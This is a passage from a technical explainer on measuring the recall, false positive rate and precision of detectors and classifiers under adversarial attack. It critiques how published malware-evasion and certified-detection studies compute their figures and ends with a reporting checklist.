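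An evaluator can draw the curve without repeating the attack at every budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that flips a decision. If d is the size of the change it finds for a positive, then

recall at budget ε = share of positives with d > ε

where d is zero for positives that the detector already misses. In the linear example, d is the margin divided by 100. The resulting inputs lie just below τ, and a different threshold would require a new set of distances.

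For a deep network, the attack may miss the smallest change, so each d is an upper bound on the true minimum and the curve is an upper bound on worst-case recall. An evaluator can run several attacks and keep the smallest d for each input. More attacks or queries can then lower the curve but not raise it.

Scionis and colleagues tested this on 30 existing image classifiers trained to resist attacks. They combined several minimum-norm attacks, using up to 12,000 queries per image, and compared the result with AutoAttack. The largest difference at a standard budget was for an ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. When the budget limited the change to each pixel, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points on the 13 models they had not used to design the combination.

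Rankings changed considerably with the budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Here the budget limited the Euclidean size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Rankings also depended on the kind of limit. One classifier ranked first over the whole curve when the budget capped each pixel's change, but 16th under the Euclidean limit and 13th under a limit on the number of values changed.

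Scionis and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can save queries by rejecting a new model early. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, further queries cannot raise it, so the new model will rank lower in a benchmark that stops at 12,000 queries. This does not prove that the established model is more robust, because a stronger attack could still lower its curve. All the attacks in the combination use gradients, so they may overestimate the robustness of a defence that makes gradients uninformative.

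### From attack success rate to recall

Once the attack has run, the evaluator has to turn its successes into recall. Let P be the number of positives, D the number detected before the attack, and S the number of those D that the attack pushes below τ. If the positives that the detector missed before stay missed,

recall under attack = (D − S)/P = (D/P) × (1 − S/D)

Here D/P is clean recall and S/D is the ASR, so

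recall under attack = clean recall × (1 − ASR)

In the running example, a shift of 1 removes 38 of the 75 detected positives. The ASR is about 50%, and recall falls to 75% × (1 − 50%), which is 37% when calculated from unrounded inputs.

The formula gives the wrong answer if the ASR has a different denominator. Some researchers divide by all positives and count those that were already missed as successes. By that count, 63 of the 100 positives in the example evade detection, so recall is 1 − 63% = 37%. Multiplying this by clean recall would count the original misses twice and give 28%. With the grey-patch control of Liang and colleagues, the formula should use recall with the grey patch in place instead of clean recall.

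Perturbing the missed positives can also make the detector catch some of them. This happens most easily when the attacker cannot see the detector's scores, as with a perturbation built on another model. An attacker who can see that an input already evades detection would leave it alone. If five of the 25 missed positives score above τ after perturbation, recall is 42% instead of 37%.

If only a share a of the positives comes from the attacker, the factor becomes 1 − a × ASR.

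Averaging clean recall and ASR before combining them causes a further error. Suppose a detector has a clean recall of 90% and an ASR of 10% in one month, then a clean recall of 30% and an ASR of 90% in the next. Its recall under attack is 81% in the first month and 3% in the second, which averages 42%. Multiplying the average clean recall by one minus the average ASR gives only 30%. The evaluator should apply the formula to each month and each threshold separately, then average the results.

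### Detectors that catch different positives

A detector that catches only the easiest positives can have a low ASR because it had little to lose. Suppose two detectors face the same 100 positives:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 90 | 40 |
| Lost to the attack | 45 | 8 |
| ASR | 50% | 20% |
| Recall under attack | 45% | 32% |
| Lost among the 40 that both detected | 4 | 8 |
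| ASR on those 40 | 10% | 20% |

B has the lower ASR, but A catches more positives under attack. A also loses fewer of the positives that both detectors caught. A's ASR is higher because, before the attack, it caught 50 harder positives that B missed, and the attack made A miss 41 of them.

This is why Li and colleagues attacked only the malware that all nine of their models detected at a given false positive rate (FPR). A common set gives every model the same denominator and separates the effect of the attack from ordinary misses. But a file that any model misses drops out for all of them, so the weakest model limits the size of the set. Of the 1,337 malicious programs in their September 2024 data, only 54 were in the common set at an FPR of 0.5%. With 54 files, an ASR of 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

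The files in a common set also tend to have large margins, so an attack succeeds less often on them than on everything a model detects. Recall under attack over all positives avoids this, because every detector again has the same denominator. It counts ordinary misses together with those the attack causes, but both harm an operator. Reporting it beside clean recall and the common-set ASR shows how much each kind of miss contributes.

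### Attacked inputs added to the clean test set

Precision needs a test set with a realistic mix of classes. An evaluator who adds attacked positives to the clean test set, instead of replacing the originals, changes that mix. For an evasion shift of 1 in the running example:

| Test set | Positives | True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 75 | 9 | 75% | 89% |
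| Attacked copies replace the originals | 100 | 37 | 9 | 37% | 80% |
| Attacked copies added to the originals | 200 | 112 | 9 | 56% | 93% |

Adding the attacked copies raises precision from 89% to 93%, even though the detector does worse on them, because the 37 copies it still catches count as extra true positives while the number of negatives stays at 900. Prevalence rises from 10% to 18%. The pooled recall of 56% is the average of 75% on the originals and 37% on the copies.

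If the evaluator adds only the copies that evaded detection, precision cannot change, because the detector flags the same inputs as before. Pooled recall also has a lower limit, since a detector that catches every original and misses every copy still scores 50%.

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, used a pooled set of this kind to test defences for three families of Windows malware. Their attack tries changes such as appending harmless content or renaming a file's sections until the detector passes the file or the attack runs out of permitted changes. It then undoes any changes that it did not need. They compared a detector trained on ordinary files with one they retrained once on attacked files and one they retrained repeatedly as the attack adapted. The evasion rate is the share of all submitted malware that got past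 the detector:

| Family and training | Clean recall | Pooled recall | Evasion rate | Precision, clean and pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes, ordinary | 100% | 51% | 95.83% | 100%, 100% |
| Mokes, retrained once | 100% | 94% | 6.25% | 100%, 100% |
| Mokes, retrained repeatedly | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Strab, ordinary | 89% | 50% | 77.36% | 92%, 92% |
| Strab, retrained once | 89% | 61% | 45.28% | 96%, 96% |
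| Strab, retrained repeatedly | 98% | 96% | 1.89% | 98%, 98% |
| DCRat, ordinary | 96% | 49% | 96.00% | 100%, 100% |
| DCRat, retrained once | 98% | 52% | 90.00% | 100%, 100% |
| DCRat, retrained repeatedly | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% |

The ordinary Mokes detector caught about 4% of the attacked files, though it appears to keep half its recall when unattacked files are also counted.

Precision is the same on both test sets in every row. The published percentages are consistent with Jurečková and colleagues starting with 100 test files per family, 48 to 53 of them malicious, and adding only the copies that evaded detection. For example, after one round of retraining, their Mokes detector caught all 48 original malicious files but missed three of the copies. Recall is then 48 out of 51, or 94%, as published. Adding all 48 copies would have given 97%.

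For the ordinary Strab detector, the figures imply 47 true positives and 4 false positives on the clean set. If the attacked copies had replaced the originals, the detector would have caught 6 to 12 of the 53 files, depending on whether the evasions included files it had already missed. Precision would then have been between 60% and 75%, compared with the published 92%.

The evasion rates do not depend on the pooling, so the large improvement from repeated retraining is real for this attack. The evidence for the "near-total immunity" that Jurečková and colleagues claim is weaker. With 48 malicious files, finding no evasions is compatible with a true evasion rate of about 6%. They also tested the detector against the same type of attack they had trained it on, and a different type might succeed more often.

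### Bounds from a proof

A mathematical guarantee gives a bound from the other side. Suppose a proof shows that changing an input by an amount ε can move its score by at most Lε. The constant L is called a Lipschitz constant. A positive that scores above τ + Lε must stay above τ, and a negative that scores below τ − Lε must stay below it. Therefore:

worst-case recall ≥ share of positives with score > τ + Lε

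worst-case FPR ≤ share of negatives with score > τ − Lε

Certified recall is the share of positives that score above τ + Lε. For a linear detector with a per-feature budget, L is the sum of the absolute weights, and the bounds are exact apart from ties and limits on individual features. In the running example, L is 100, so a budget of 0.01 gives a certified recall of 37% and a maximum FPR of 9%, which match the results of the strongest attack.

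For a deep network, the smallest L that anyone can prove is usually too large. Suppose the true worst case is the same as in the linear example, but the best available proof gives only L = 200, and the evaluator's attacks achieve only half the possible shift:

| | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with L = 200 | At least 9% | At most 37% | At least 3% |
| True worst case | 37% | 9% | 31% |
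| Attacks with a shift of 0.5 | At most 57% | At least 3% | At most 65% |

The evaluator would know only that recall is between 9% and 57%. A stronger attack would lower the upper limit, and a tighter proof would raise the lower limit.

Earlier researchers obtained guarantees for object detectors without using a Lipschitz constant. In *DetectorGuard* (2021), Xiang and Mittal protected an object detector against patches that hide objects. They added a second component, designed to resist small patches, that predicts where objects are in the image. If it finds an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. The false alert rate is the share of unaltered images that trigger an alert. Because it counts images rather than boxes, it cannot replace the FPR in the formula for precision. An alert indicates that an object may be hidden but does not draw the missing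 box.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022), by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, returns bounding boxes instead of alerts. It divides the image along many lines, covers one side of each line at a time, runs the detector on each partly covered image and combines the resulting boxes. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, covering that side removes the patch. Certified recall is the share of true objects that the system is guaranteed to detect, wherever the attacker puts a patch of the permitted size and whatever the patch contains.

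### Rejecting inputs close to a boundary

A more recent system guarantees that it will reject adversarial inputs, but it also rejects some clean ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, add a detector to a multiclass image classifier. A positive is an altered image that has changed the classifier's decision, and a negative is a clean image, so recall is the share of successful attacks that the system rejects.

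The classifier gives each class a score. Let q be the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and suppose an attack changes the decision from "cat" to "dog". Before the attack, "cat" led "dog" by at least q(clean). Afterwards, "dog" leads "cat" by at least q(attacked). The difference between the two scores has therefore moved by at least q(clean) + q(attacked). With a Euclidean budget ε, it can move by at most √2·Lε, so

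q(attacked) ≤ √2·Lε − q(clean)

The system does not have the clean image, but q(clean) cannot be negative. The system can therefore catch every successful attack within the budget by rejecting all images with q up to √2·Lε. As the budget grows, this cutoff rises and the system rejects more clean images.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose design ensures that L is 1. They also tested VGG16, an ordinary network for which no useful L is known, by estimating a local value from each image and a slightly altered copy. The table adds the precision that SortNet would have if 10% of inputs were successful attacks:

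| Budget ε | SortNet recall | SortNet FPR | SortNet precision | VGG16 recall | VGG16 FPR | VGG16 attacks with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% | 51% | 100% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% | 26% | 100% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% | 16% | 100% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% | 10% | – | – | – |

At a budget of 1.0, SortNet's guarantee is nearly useless because the system rejects 95% of clean images. Even this budget is fairly small, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the per-pixel limit in many of the attacks described earlier, gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7.

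Zhang and colleagues report a lower FPR for their rule than for an older rule that rejects any image whose guaranteed safe radius is below ε. At a budget of 0.3, the older rule rejected 59% of clean images on SortNet. But by the paper's formulas, the safe radius is q/(√2·L), so both rules reject an image when q is below √2·Lε. The lower FPR may come from the constants used in each calculation, and is not clear evidence that their rule is better.

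Zhang and colleagues measured the 100% recall for VGG16 on the attacks they ran. The last column gives the share of those attacks, 76% to 83%, for which the estimated L was large enough for the proof to apply. Checking this requires the original clean image, which an evaluator has but an operator doesn't, so the operator cannot tell which inputs the guarantee covers. That share is also not a lower bound on recall against other attacks.

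Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that aims to change the decision while making q as large as possible, so that it exceeds the cutoff. On CIFAR-10, no attempt both changed the decision and escaped rejection. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at most 2.8% did. Adversarial training increased the q of clean images, so fewer of them were rejected. With a second version of the VGG16 detector, it lowered the FPR at a budget of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, while recall stayed at 99% or more.

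### What to report

A reader needs the threshold, the attacker's limits and the raw counts to interpret a result or recalculate it for another mix of inputs. For an evasion shift of 1 in the running example, a report could state:

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Threshold and realised FPR | τ = 2.33, FPR 1% |
| Attacker's knowledge | Model weights and threshold |
| Permitted change | At most 0.01 per feature |
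| Attack and effort | Exact solution for a linear model; otherwise the attacks, steps, restarts, queries and result of the unit test |
| Positives detected | 75 of 100 before, 37 of 100 after |
| ASR and its denominator | 50% of the 75 detected before the attack |
| Recall at other budgets | 57% at 0.005, 9% at 0.02 |
| FPR on attacked negatives | 9% |
| Precision and prevalence | 80% with attacked positives, 31% with both classes attacked, at 10% prevalence |
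| Test set | Attacked copies replace the originals |
| Inputs set aside for review | None; otherwise the number in each class |
| Proven limits | Recall at least 37%, FPR at most 9% |
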